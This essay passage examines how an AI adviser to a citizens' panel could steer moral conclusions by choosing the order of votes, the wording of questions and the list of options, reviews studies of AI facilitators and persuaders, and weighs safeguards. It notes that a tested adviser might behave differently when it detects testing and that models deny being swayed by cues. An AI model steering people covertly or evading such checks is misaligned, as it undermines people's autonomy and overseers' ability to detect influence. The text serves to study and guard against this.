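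### Juries and the order of verdicts

A jury may have to decide whether a defendant is guilty of a serious crime, a lesser one, or nothing. In *Order Effects in Multiple Decisions by Groups*, James Davis and colleagues (1984) had mock juries consider several charges against the same defendant. They showed that the order of the charges could affect the verdicts, even though the jurors had the same evidence and could discuss it.

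*Considering the Harshest Verdict First* (Greenberg, Williams and O'Brien, 1986) found that mock jurors told to start with the harshest verdict gave harsher verdicts than those told to start with the most lenient. This may be because the first verdict becomes a reference point, and jurors then look for reasons to move away from it. If so, a panel that starts with the most demanding duty to future people may settle on a more demanding one than a panel that starts from no duty and works upwards. The experiment measured jurors' individual verdicts, so it is weaker evidence about what group discussion can correct.

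Courts have made rules about the order in which jurors consider charges. Some American judges tell jurors that they must all agree to acquit on the greater charge before they consider a lesser one. Others let jurors move on to the lesser charge if they cannot agree after reasonable efforts. In *United States v. Tsanas* (1978), a federal appeals court held that neither instruction was legally wrong, and that a defendant who asks in time should get whichever he prefers.

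That solution works because a trial has one defendant whose interests the rule is meant to protect. Dora, Emil and Faye would each ask for a different order, since each wins under two of the six possible orders. A panel could let the members most at risk from a decision choose the order, but the people most affected by a panel on future generations are not present to choose.

### How an assembly divided a moral question

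In April 2017, the Irish Citizens' Assembly voted on Article 40.3.3 of the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and so prevented most abortions. Members voted in stages. First, 87 per cent voted against keeping the article unchanged. Next, 56 per cent voted to replace or amend it, and 44 per cent voted to delete it. Finally, 57 per cent preferred replacing it with a clause that explicitly let parliament make laws on abortion to replacing it with one that dealt with abortion directly in the constitution.

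The percentages do not show anyone's full ranking, but on one plausible reading the form of the votes could matter a great deal. Suppose everyone who wanted deletion supported the power for parliament at the last stage, and everyone who wanted a direct provision preferred that power to deletion. Only 13 per cent would then have ranked the power for parliament first, compared with 44 per cent for deletion and 43 per cent for a direct provision. Yet it would have been the Condorcet winner, beating deletion by 56 to 44 and a direct provision by 57 to 43.

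On this reading, one-to-one votes would have produced the same clause in any order, so the assembly's result was more robust than a sequence of narrow majorities suggests. A single vote by first choice would have led to deletion. An adviser could also have asked at the start whether members wanted a clear decision, either to delete the article or to replace it with a direct provision. If members had voted for whichever group of options contained their favourite, 87 per cent would have said yes, eliminating the clause that could beat either rival one-to-one. Weeks of discussion might have helped members notice how the question steered the result, but discussion alone would not have changed the count.

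### Questions that arrive before the members

Much of the framing in a mini-public happens before anyone meets. Mauro Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, argues that framing is a challenge for deliberative democracy as well as for research on public opinion, because deliberation takes place within some framing of the issue. Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects*, also treat frames as a problem but think well-designed mini-publics might overcome them. Their hope is reasonable if members can hear rival descriptions of the issue and question the one they were given. A panel that can only answer the question as written is less likely to overcome its framing.

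Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met in 2020 to consider how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament had made that target law the year before. The campaign group Extinction Rebellion, which had called for a citizens' assembly and for net zero by 2025, objected that the question took the 2050 date for granted.

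The committees had a fair reason to ask how to meet the target. Parliament had already decided the date, and an assembly that spent its weekends debating it might have had little time for homes, transport and farming. But the question encourages people to compare ways of meeting the target, and someone who thinks the date is far too late must first object to the question.

This is closer to leaving an option off the list than to framing in the strict sense, because 2025 and 2050 are different policies, not two descriptions of one. The case shows that a commissioning body can narrow a discussion, but nobody ran a second assembly with the earlier date, so it is unclear how much the narrower question changed the recommendations. A panel's rules could let members rewrite their question by majority vote, but if an adviser drafted the first version, members would still start from its wording.

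### One adviser for sixty people

When an adviser writes one summary for everyone, all the members of a group start from the same description, however long they then talk. Discussion did least to reduce framing effects in groups like this. Members who consult the adviser privately when they disagree may also hear less from one another.

The adviser could help create mixed groups by preparing two versions of each summary, distributing them at random, and telling members to compare them. This should work well against the effects of equivalent wordings, since members can see that the content is the same. It works less well against a choice of emphasis, because an adviser that writes both versions can make one weak. In that case, the other version would have to be written by members who hold the opposing view, or by a second adviser with no stake in the first one's success.

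Mixed groups would do less to reduce the effect of the order of linked questions. Dora, Emil and Faye could explain their views to one another perfectly and still split two to one on every proposition, so the order would matter as much as before.

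## What AI advisers have been shown to do inside fixed procedures

In November 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind asked groups of three people to divide real money among charities, with an AI facilitator in most of the discussions. In their main comparison, they told the facilitators to stay neutral and introduce no ideas, which is similar to how the panel's adviser works. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the facilitators changed where some of the money went.

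### Dividing money among charities

Each group held three discussions, each about three charities from a list of nine. Members privately divided a budget among the three charities, typed messages to one another for five minutes, then privately divided the budget again. The average of their final answers became the group's decision. Groups that agreed more closely had more say in how the researchers paid out $7,200. The researchers therefore fixed the members, the options, the time limit and the method of counting, much as the panel's organisers did.

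One study, with 204 participants, compared three AI models that had only a brief instruction to help the group agree. The other study, with 675 participants, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two kinds of facilitator with no facilitator. One kind summarised the discussion, while the other watched for problems such as a silent member or a hasty agreement and usually responded with a question. The table shows results from the larger study.

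| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in consensus, on a 100-point scale | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in the number of messages per member | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| How far members felt heard, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Change in the share for Global Fund for Women, in percentage points | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |

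Neither facilitator significantly raised consensus. There was little room to raise it, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement. But groups with a facilitator gave 5.5 percentage points less to Global Fund for Women, a charity that supports women's rights. That is about a sixth of the 33 per cent each charity would get in an equal split.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal and they did not feel more heard. If the panel's organisers judged their adviser by a satisfaction survey, they would probably miss an effect like this.

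Parisi and colleagues call the shift "algorithmic steering", although nobody had told the facilitators to favour or disfavour any charity. This may be more awkward for the organisers than deliberate steering, because a neutral adviser can apparently change a group's conclusion without anyone intending it.

The proposed mechanism is that a facilitator turns a casual suggestion into a formal proposal by restating it. Suppose one member suggests, without much thought, giving 60 per cent to one charity and 20 per cent to each of the others. In an ordinary chat, the group might ignore the suggestion. Once a facilitator restates it, the others start bargaining from its numbers. Parisi and colleagues found many such restatements in the transcripts. The shifts were also larger for charities on which people without a facilitator differed most, where an unusual number can have more influence.

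The explanation does not fit all the results. The summarising facilitator wrote more per discussion than the questioning one (about 186 words against 120), but the questioning one was associated with the larger fall (5.5 points against 3.8). People may change an allocation when someone asks them to justify it, or the difference may be chance. An experimenter could test the explanation by having a facilitator repeat proposals picked at random.

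The summarising facilitator's instructions suggest another way an adviser could steer a group. In one sample reply, the facilitator asks whether the group agrees on the main priority first, and offers urgency, fairness and long-term impact as options. In another, it observes that everyone seems to want to help "people over planet". With replies like these, a facilitator whose instructions are meant to keep it neutral still proposes which question to take first and what the disagreement is about. The panel's adviser had the same power when it suggested a dimension to Ruth, Omar and Ines.

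The evidence for the shift itself is weaker than it first looks. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible comparisons, and about one in twenty such comparisons will look significant by chance. Both falls had p-values below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. But members of a group talk to one another, so their answers are not independent. If three members always agree, they amount to one observation, and a test that counted them separately could give a p-value of 0.001 when the right figure was about 0.06. Parisi and colleagues also planned the size of their study around consensus and describe the analysis of single charities as exploratory.

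In the smaller study, groups with a Gemini facilitator gave unusually large shares to an animal welfare charity. All discussions in that study had a facilitator, so the comparison relies on groups from the larger study.

The participants also had the same information and little reason to quarrel. The researchers chose fast models and turned off extended reasoning to keep the chat moving. The study had no human facilitators for comparison, so it is unclear whether a person summarising the same chat would have had the same effect.

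*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) did include human facilitators. The researchers had 281 groups of five choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event. The facts taken together favoured Eldoron, but the researchers distributed them so that each member's share favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either a person or the AI model GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities.

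The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the members who took part least, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed the groups' choices. This is somewhat reassuring about an adviser that only manages the conversation. However, the choices were hard to change because all five members of each group started out leaning towards the same wrong answer. An adviser to a moral panel might have more influence, since the members will often start out divided and the adviser has read the whole evidence pack.

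### A machine that writes the group's statement

Some AI systems write the conclusion as well. In 2024, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers introduced the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for people who disagree. The team named it after Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

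Each member of a small group first writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts a set of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings. The group votes on the leading candidates. Members write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these to draft and rank a new set of statements. In the experiments, members finally chose between the winners from before and after the criticisms.

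People endorsed these AI statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI statements, in evaluations with over 5,700 participants. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to this success.

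The Schulze method compares every pair of candidates and picks the Condorcet winner if the list contains one. It doesn't require anyone to choose an order of votes, so an adviser that used it would lose the power to set that order but would still write the list of candidates.

Suppose the panel must say what share of their income people today should give up for future generations, and the middle member favours 3 per cent. If the adviser drafts statements at every level from nothing to 10 per cent, the 3 per cent statement wins. If it drafts 32 statements that all set the share at 5 per cent or more and differ in their reasons and tone, a 5 per cent statement wins. The voting rule has still worked correctly and counted every member's ranking equally. Members can object that 5 per cent is too much, but the adviser also writes the revised statements.

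The adviser's predictions also affect which drafts the group sees. If it overestimates how much twenty members will like a draft, it credits that draft with support nobody has expressed, and the group may never see a draft it would have liked more. Voting on the leading drafts gives members some protection, as long as the adviser has to show them several.

A predecessor of the Habermas Machine let researchers vary how much each person's preferences counted, from weighing everyone's equally to considering only those of the most dissatisfied member. The organisers could choose the weighting in advance, and Tessler and colleagues see an explicit rule for combining rankings as a transparent way to control whose views count.

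The criticism stage is harder to control. After the first round, the statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, but after the criticisms they gave minority views extra weight. One possible reason is that people who dislike a statement have more to say about it. Some organisers would welcome this, since a minority has most to fear from a hostile conclusion. But an adviser could also use the number of rounds to influence the result, inviting criticism to help the minority or stopping at the first draft to help the majority. The panel's rules set a final day but don't say how many drafts a statement must go through.

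Zaghouani collects several objections to building a system around agreement. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Others object that participants cannot see whose views shaped which phrases.

In Dora, Emil and Faye's panel, such a statement could hide a disagreement. Emil and Faye both reject large sacrifices, but only Emil thinks that future people count equally. A statement that people today need not make large sacrifices would please both their blocs and win 40 of the 60 votes. But it would leave open whether future people count equally, so the adviser could choose either answer if it later had to apply the statement to a new question.

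### How much persuasion depends on information

Panel members can also question the adviser in private, which gives it a chance to persuade them one at a time. The organisers' control over the evidence should restrain the adviser if AI systems persuade mainly by supplying facts, but it will help much less if they persuade mainly through emphasis and wording.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and skilled people persuade. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a persuader, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included the top performers in a persuasion tournament and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, were paid to research them for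 about eight hours, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are measured relative to a chat about a non-political topic. For coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In a separate experiment with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

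The models wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote replies of about 51 words at human speed, and it no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. They conclude that AI's advantage comes from giving a lot of information quickly.

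That conclusion is about the AI's advantage over human persuaders, and it leaves much of the AI's persuasive effect unexplained. The unrestricted AI moved people by about 14 points. With limits on length and speed, it still moved them by about 10, an effect as large as any the best human persuaders achieved.

The experiment does not separate facts from framing either. A reply of 294 words has room for more facts than one of 51, but also for more repetition, examples and choice about what to stress. The researchers had told the models to persuade by supplying information, because earlier work had found this the most effective approach. The coached debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation than before, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. This is weak evidence that more facts are not always enough, since the increase was fewer than two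 claims per conversation and may have been too small to matter.

Even if facts account for most of an adviser's persuasive effect, a closed evidence pack leaves it a good deal of room to influence members. Suppose the pack holds 100 findings that favour restoring a wetland and 100 that favour draining it, and a member remembers ten of each. The adviser can remind her of thirty more, all in favour of draining. Every one is accurate and approved by the organisers, but they are new information to her. The rule on evidence limits what the panel may consider, but the adviser can still change which findings a member has in mind when she votes.

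This kind of selection should become harder as members learn the pack. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. On these figures, knowledge seems to help, but not very much. Unlike the panel's members, however, the participants had not studied a common set of evidence.

To isolate the effects of order and wording, an experiment would have to give everyone the same facts and let the AI choose only how to present them. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Parisi and colleagues tried to do this. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators could choose which proposals to repeat and which questions to ask.

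### Advice when the facts are already known

Experiments on moral advice come closer, because a short dilemma states all the facts. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o. In one example, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

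Some participants received advice to act in the person's own interest. In the laptop case, this advice stressed what he could do with an extra $100 and predicted that his uncle would understand. Others received advice to act for someone else's benefit, which stressed trust and the value of keeping a promise. Neither version contained new facts about the sale, although both included guesses about how the uncle would feel. The two groups' answers differed by about 13 points on a 100-point scale from the selfish choice to the generous one.

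The versions differed in more than framing in the strict sense, since each argued for a conclusion and the guesses about the uncle had some content. But the size of the gap suggests that an AI system can move moral judgments without supplying new findings. On a panel, two briefings based on the same evidence might produce a similar gap if one stressed promises to future people and the other stressed the needs of living people.

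The advice swayed people equally whether Landes and colleagues attributed it to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. In a second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI system for advice on problems of their own choosing. For half of them, the researchers had made the system nearly useless. For example, it told one participant with unhelpful teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Later, all of them received ordinary advice on a dilemma from what they thought was the same system. This advice changed the answers of those who had seen the useless replies just as much as it changed the answers of the others.

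That result weakens the earlier worry that an adviser could win members' trust by starting with easy questions, because Landes and colleagues' participants did not need that trust. An adviser might gain little from arranging its early answers to impress members, but members who catch it in a foolish mistake may be no more cautious afterwards.

In a third experiment, recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none, though absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive. Landes and colleagues infer that people judge each piece of advice as it comes and defer if it seems good enough. The panel's adviser is not supposed to recommend anything, but members might take it as a recommendation if the adviser wrote that the discussion seems to be moving towards a view, or that one option now has fewer objections.

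It is hard to say how far these effects would carry over to group decisions about moral questions. Selling a laptop is a smaller matter than deciding what people owe to future generations, and the participants had nobody to discuss it with. In the second experiment, answers changed by an average of 18.5 points after the advice, but no group answered twice without advice, so part of that change may be people answering slightly differently the second time.

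An adviser's own moral judgments can also depend on wording. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had AI models from five families make choices such as which of two groups of people to save from death. They then added a short cue, for instance that the user would prefer to save one of the groups. Across three sets of questions, such cues changed how often the models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. In an extreme case, on a test of age bias, one added sentence cut this rate from 47 per cent to 2 per cent, and the opposite sentence raised it to 95 per cent.

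These were forced choices between two letters, so they may not predict what a model would write in a long briefing. But they give the organisers reason to worry about members questioning the adviser in private, even when the adviser is not trying to steer anyone. A member who says which side she favours before asking about a moral problem may get different guidance than a neighbour who does not. Letting the models reason before answering weakened the effect of a user's stated preference and strengthened the effect of worked examples. A member could exploit the effect of examples by giving the adviser a few that all favour her side and then circulating its answer as neutral advice.

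Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect on the models. When the researchers asked about these cases, the models usually identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. An adviser's own account is therefore poor evidence of what influenced it.

### Comparing AI influence with a deliberative poll

When an AI adviser changes a member's mind, she may have learned something, which may be what the organisers wanted. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging such changes by comparing them with changes of opinion in deliberative polls. If people's views shift in the same direction after talking to an AI as other people's did after balanced briefings and a weekend of discussion, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign.

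Researchers assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six AI models. Most discussed a policy topic from one of four earlier polls, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. Across 65 proposals, average opinion changes after the policy chats tended to match those in the polls. The travel chats produced no such pattern, so the match came from discussing the policies. The six models did not differ significantly in how they moved opinion.

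In the polls on US policy, opinions became less spread out, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. After the AI chats, by contrast, opinions were slightly more spread out, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance, and the gap between the parties stayed about the same. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt suggest in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the models may have been telling people what they wanted to hear. Another possibility is that people move closer together only when they have to answer one another. In either case, sixty private conversations with a good adviser may be a poor substitute for a panel's discussion.

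The comparison offers the panel another possible baseline, which is what a similar group would conclude after a fair discussion. Using it doesn't require deciding which conclusion is right, but the baseline still depends on presentation, because every poll had its own briefings, wording and order of topics. Kroner Dale and colleagues also point out that a model could move people in the right direction for bad reasons, for example by presenting only one side.

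A more basic weakness of the test is that it measures the overall match across 65 proposals, so it could miss an adviser that steers towards one particular conclusion. Such an adviser could treat 64 questions fairly and push moderately on the last, and the overall match would hardly change. Hewitt and colleagues do not present a good score as proof that an influence is harmless, and they warn developers against training models to achieve one.

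### An adviser that only asks questions

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested an AI system that only helps people examine their own views before they meet, rather than informing or summarising. It asks what they know, what they are assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. It is instructed not to press people to change their minds, and it does not supply facts even when asked.

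The trial had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three. They read a neutral summary of a controversial policy, such as police use of live facial recognition in public. Then they spent seven minutes chatting with the AI, writing their thoughts on similar questions, or watching an unrelated video. After that, each group discussed the policy.

| Preparation | Changed their answer before the discussion | Average total change by the end, on a 7-point scale | Narrowing of the range of views during discussion |
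|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with the AI | 30.1 per cent | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing alone | 23.0 per cent | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4 per cent | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Groups whose members had talked to the AI had better discussions, measured by how well people justified their claims, responded to objections and looked for common ground. About 62 per cent of these groups scored above the median group in the video condition. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement, and people who wrote had somewhat more extreme opinions before they met than people who watched the video.

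The same AI model conducted the reflective chats and rated the messages, so its scores may be biased towards the style of thinking it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its ratings against those of another model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount and in the same directions. This is the best evidence here that rules can limit an adviser's influence. A system that may only ask questions seems able to improve a discussion without changing its conclusion. But the trial may have missed small shifts, and an adviser could still steer people through its questions, for example by asking about a policy's costs before its benefits.

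The timing of the changes is less reassuring. Nearly a third of the people who talked to the AI changed their answers before they had met anyone else, and they then changed less during the discussion. The AI in this trial had no reason to favor any answer, but an adviser that did would reach members alone and early, while many were still willing to change their answers. In Druckman and Nelson's experiments, discussion with people who had heard an opposing wording removed much of the framing effect, but in Li and colleagues' trial, everyone in a group had prepared in the same way.

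### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested a capable adviser trying to steer a long moral deliberation under fixed rules. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' work were trying to change people's views, but they spoke to one person at a time for about 15 minutes and could use any facts they liked. The facilitators and reflective systems worked with groups, but nobody had asked them to bring about a particular result.

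A direct test would give many panels the same evidence pack, deadline and rules for members. Researchers would randomly assign each panel's adviser to work for or against a conclusion. The difference between the two groups' results would measure the adviser's power to steer. Researchers would not need to define a neutral presentation, because the adviser would have an aim in every panel.

Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose a panel has a 35 per cent chance of accepting large sacrifices when the adviser works against them, and a 65 per cent chance when it works for them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 86 panels of sixty, or more than 5,000 people deliberating for several days. They could use fewer panels if they counted how many votes moved in each one instead of recording only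 which side won. They would also have to tell the participants afterwards that the adviser had been trying to influence them, and some might reasonably object to having reached a moral conclusion that way.

A smaller version could test sequencing alone by letting the adviser choose the order of P, the conditional and R, but not their wording. The adviser's power over Dora, Emil and Faye depended on the rule that earlier decisions bind later ones. Real members who saw what their first two answers implied might refuse to accept the third, or ask to vote on the first again.

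## Whether steering by order and wording can be detected and cancelled

The organisers of a panel can limit steering by taking choices away from the adviser, or they can look for signs that it has steered. The adviser can add options, order them and describe them, and most safeguards limit only one or two of these powers.

### Announcing the order or drawing it by lot

If the adviser must publish the whole order of votes before the first session, it can no longer choose each vote after seeing the result of the last. But it still picks the order, and it may not need to know the members' views to pick one that suits it. If members vote sincerely and their majority preferences over the three candidate duties (survival, nature and wealth) form a cycle, the duty left out of the first vote wins whichever way the cycle runs. An adviser that favours wealth can therefore leave it out of the first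 vote every time, and loses nothing if there is no cycle.

Holding an option back can backfire on the adviser if members look ahead. In a cycle of three options, the one held back never wins if everyone votes with foresight, and the direction of the cycle decides which of the other two does. Publishing the order early helps a panel whose members use it to work out where each vote leads. It does not always help. Anna, Ben and Carla adopted w under a published order when accepting a draft ended the debate. Publishing the order also leaves the adviser in control of the wording.

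Drawing the order of the options by lot stops the adviser from choosing it, provided that someone else runs the draw. In a cycle of three with sincere voters, each duty then has an equal chance of winning. But the adviser may still be able to change those chances by changing the list. Suppose it splits survival into two similar drafts before the draw, and every member ranks the two next to each other. With the cycle among Ruth, Omar and Ines, 10 of the 24 possible orders then end in wealth, 8 in a version of survival and 6 in nature. Wealth's chance rises from 33 to 42 per cent because a majority prefers it to either version of survival. The organisers therefore need to close the list and settle how to group the options before anyone draws the order.

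### Voting on linked questions together

When questions are linked, the panel can avoid taking them in any order by choosing a complete set of answers in one step. Suppose 22 members share Dora's views, 20 share Emil's and 18 share Faye's. The panel adopts the consistent set with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a member's answer to a question differs from the set's.

Now suppose the adviser asks about large sacrifices (R) twice, in different words that mean the same thing.

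| Set of answers | Disagreements with three questions | Disagreements when R appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| Dora's | 76 | 114 |
| Emil's | 80 | 102 |
| Faye's | 84 | 106 |

Dora's answers win on the original list, and Emil's win on the longer one. The only other consistent set of answers comes last on both. Repeating R gives extra weight to the question on which Dora's bloc disagrees with everyone else, although no member has changed her mind.

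Dietrich treats choosing the propositions and choosing their order as separate kinds of manipulation. He expects almost all proposed rules for linked questions to be vulnerable to manipulation through the choice of propositions, though to different degrees. The organisers could remove exact duplicates, but they would need judgment to decide when two similar questions are the same.

### Letting members set the agenda

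Members could also write, group and order the questions themselves. In principle, this takes all three powers from the adviser but gives them to members who may also want to steer.

It may also deprive the panel of useful help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best candidate when some of the relevant facts were known only to individual members. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without one. A moral panel has no known correct answer to check its conclusion against, but it also needs to bring out what its members know.

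As a compromise, members could propose questions in writing and rank them by secret ballot before the adviser joins. The adviser could then help with the discussion but not with the agenda. This works less well for questions that come up later, especially if members ask the adviser to draft them.

### How many panels it takes to detect a shift

Organisers with enough money could convene parallel panels on the same question, assign each an order and a wording by lot, and compare the results. This would show how much the presentation matters. The difficulty is that panels also differ by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

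(1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂) ÷ d² panels.

Here d is the difference between the arms, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the results within them. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection.

The largest shift that Parisi and colleagues reported in their charity experiment was 5.5 percentage points. Suppose each panel returns only yes or no, and the presentation raises the chance of a yes from 50 to 55.5 per cent. The variances are 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.555 × 0.445, which add up to 0.497. To detect a shift of that size, each arm needs 7.85 × 0.497 ÷ 0.055², or about 1,290 panels. With sixty members in each panel, the two arms would need nearly 155,000 people.

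Panels that return an allocation, such as a share of a budget, give more information. The number then depends on how widely the panels' allocations vary, as measured by the standard deviation.

| What each panel returns | Assumed standard deviation | Panels in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, near an even split | – | 1,290 |
| An allocation | 25 points | 325 |
| An allocation | 15 points | 117 |
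| An allocation | 10 points | 52 |

Nobody has measured this variation for panels on future generations, so the organisers would have to estimate it from a pilot. Even 117 panels in each arm would require about 14,000 people.

Parisi and colleagues reduced the problem by having each group hold discussions under all three conditions, so that each group could be compared with itself. By their formula, they still needed 264 groups to detect a small change in consensus. They recruited enough people for 265 groups, and 225 groups finished. A panel can't be compared with itself on a single question, because its members can't decide the question again as if they had never discussed it.

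With only 46 groups in each condition, the trial about choosing a candidate would usually miss a shift of 5.5 percentage points. Near an even split, the gap would have to be about 28 points for a trial of that size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

### When there is only one panel

A parliament usually convenes one panel, and humanity would probably hold one Long Reflection. The result of a single deliberation is very weak evidence of whether the adviser steered it. Suppose the organisers think their adviser is equally likely to be neutral or to have raised the chance of a yes vote from 50 to 55.5 per cent. If the panel votes yes, the probability that the adviser steered it rises only from 50 per cent to 0.555 ÷ (0.555 + 0.5), or 52.6 per cent.

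Dividing the panel helps a little. If thirty members read one wording, thirty read another, and all of them vote before talking, the organisers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of about 34 percentage points between the two groups' votes.

If every member secretly ranks all the options and answers all the linked questions before the official votes, anyone can later check the ballots for a majority cycle and calculate what each order would have produced. This can expose steering that depends on how votes combine, even in a single deliberation, as long as members answer honestly. It cannot expose an adviser that changed the members' judgments before they filled in their ballots. The organisers would also have to keep the ballots from the adviser until the order was settled.

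The organisers could also test the adviser instead of the panel. They could save a copy of the AI system, show it records in which the members hold different views, and check whether its order or wording changes. Detecting a difference between 35 and 65 per cent in how often it makes a given choice would take about 86 runs of the copy, instead of 86 panels. An adviser that always puts the option it favours last would pass, because its choice does not depend on the members' views. The organisers would need to vary the options too, and check whether the same one keeps appearing in the best position. Even then, the copy might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

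### Keeping only conclusions that hold under every order

The panel could adopt only the conclusions it reaches under every order tried. This guards well against sequencing, because an adviser gains nothing by choosing among orders that all lead to the same conclusion. For linked questions, the organisers can apply the rule to the secret ballots without holding extra meetings.

The rule may leave the hardest questions unanswered. When Dora, Emil and Faye each stood for twenty citizens, no answer on P, the conditional or R held under all six orders. A parliament that needed to know whether to ask for sacrifices would learn only that the panel could not settle the matter. If existing policy then stayed in place, an adviser that preferred it would get the outcome it wanted.

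Order can also change what members believe, and testing for that requires separate panels. If a conclusion must pass in every panel, chance will eliminate some conclusions that do not depend on order. For example, a conclusion with a 90 per cent chance of passing in any panel, whatever the order, will pass in all six panels only 53 per cent of the time. Requiring only five passes out of six raises that to 89 per cent, but it also admits a conclusion that one of the orders reliably defeats.

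If the panel applies the rule to wording too, someone has to supply the wordings it tries. An adviser who chose them could defeat a conclusion by including one hostile wording, or make it look robust by supplying five versions of the same friendly one. The organisers could instead ask supporters and opponents for an equal number of wordings. This would be fairer but would still miss any description that neither side thought of.

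### Rival advisers

A panel could have two AI advisers that argue for opposite conclusions and can object to each other's wording. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement, AI debate, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. These studies usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer and may have been assigned the wrong one.

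In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 human judges on unfamiliar topics in science and technology.

| Topic and arrangement | Correct before, per cent | Correct after, per cent |
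|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, two advisers | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Science and technology, two advisers | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Relying on one adviser was riskiest when the adviser was wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges abandoned 51 per cent of their correct initial answers when a lone adviser argued against them. In debates, they abandoned between 12 and 20 per cent, depending on how confident they had been. Debate was not significantly better than a single adviser at correcting initial answers that were wrong, and its advantage among sceptical judges could have been due to chance.

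The gain in the science experiment may look larger than it is, because the judges who saw debates happened to start ten points behind the others. When the researchers combined the judges' independent votes after a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. In a separate condition, judges also discussed the debate with one another, which added nothing. A panel might therefore take a secret vote after hearing both rival advisers and before its members talk, if only to have a record to compare with the final vote.

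Both experiments used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with an AI model as the judge. The judge tended to favour whichever debater spoke second, so adding a rival adviser can introduce its own order effect. The panel can limit this effect by having both advisers submit their arguments at the same time, then showing them to half the members in one order and half in the other.

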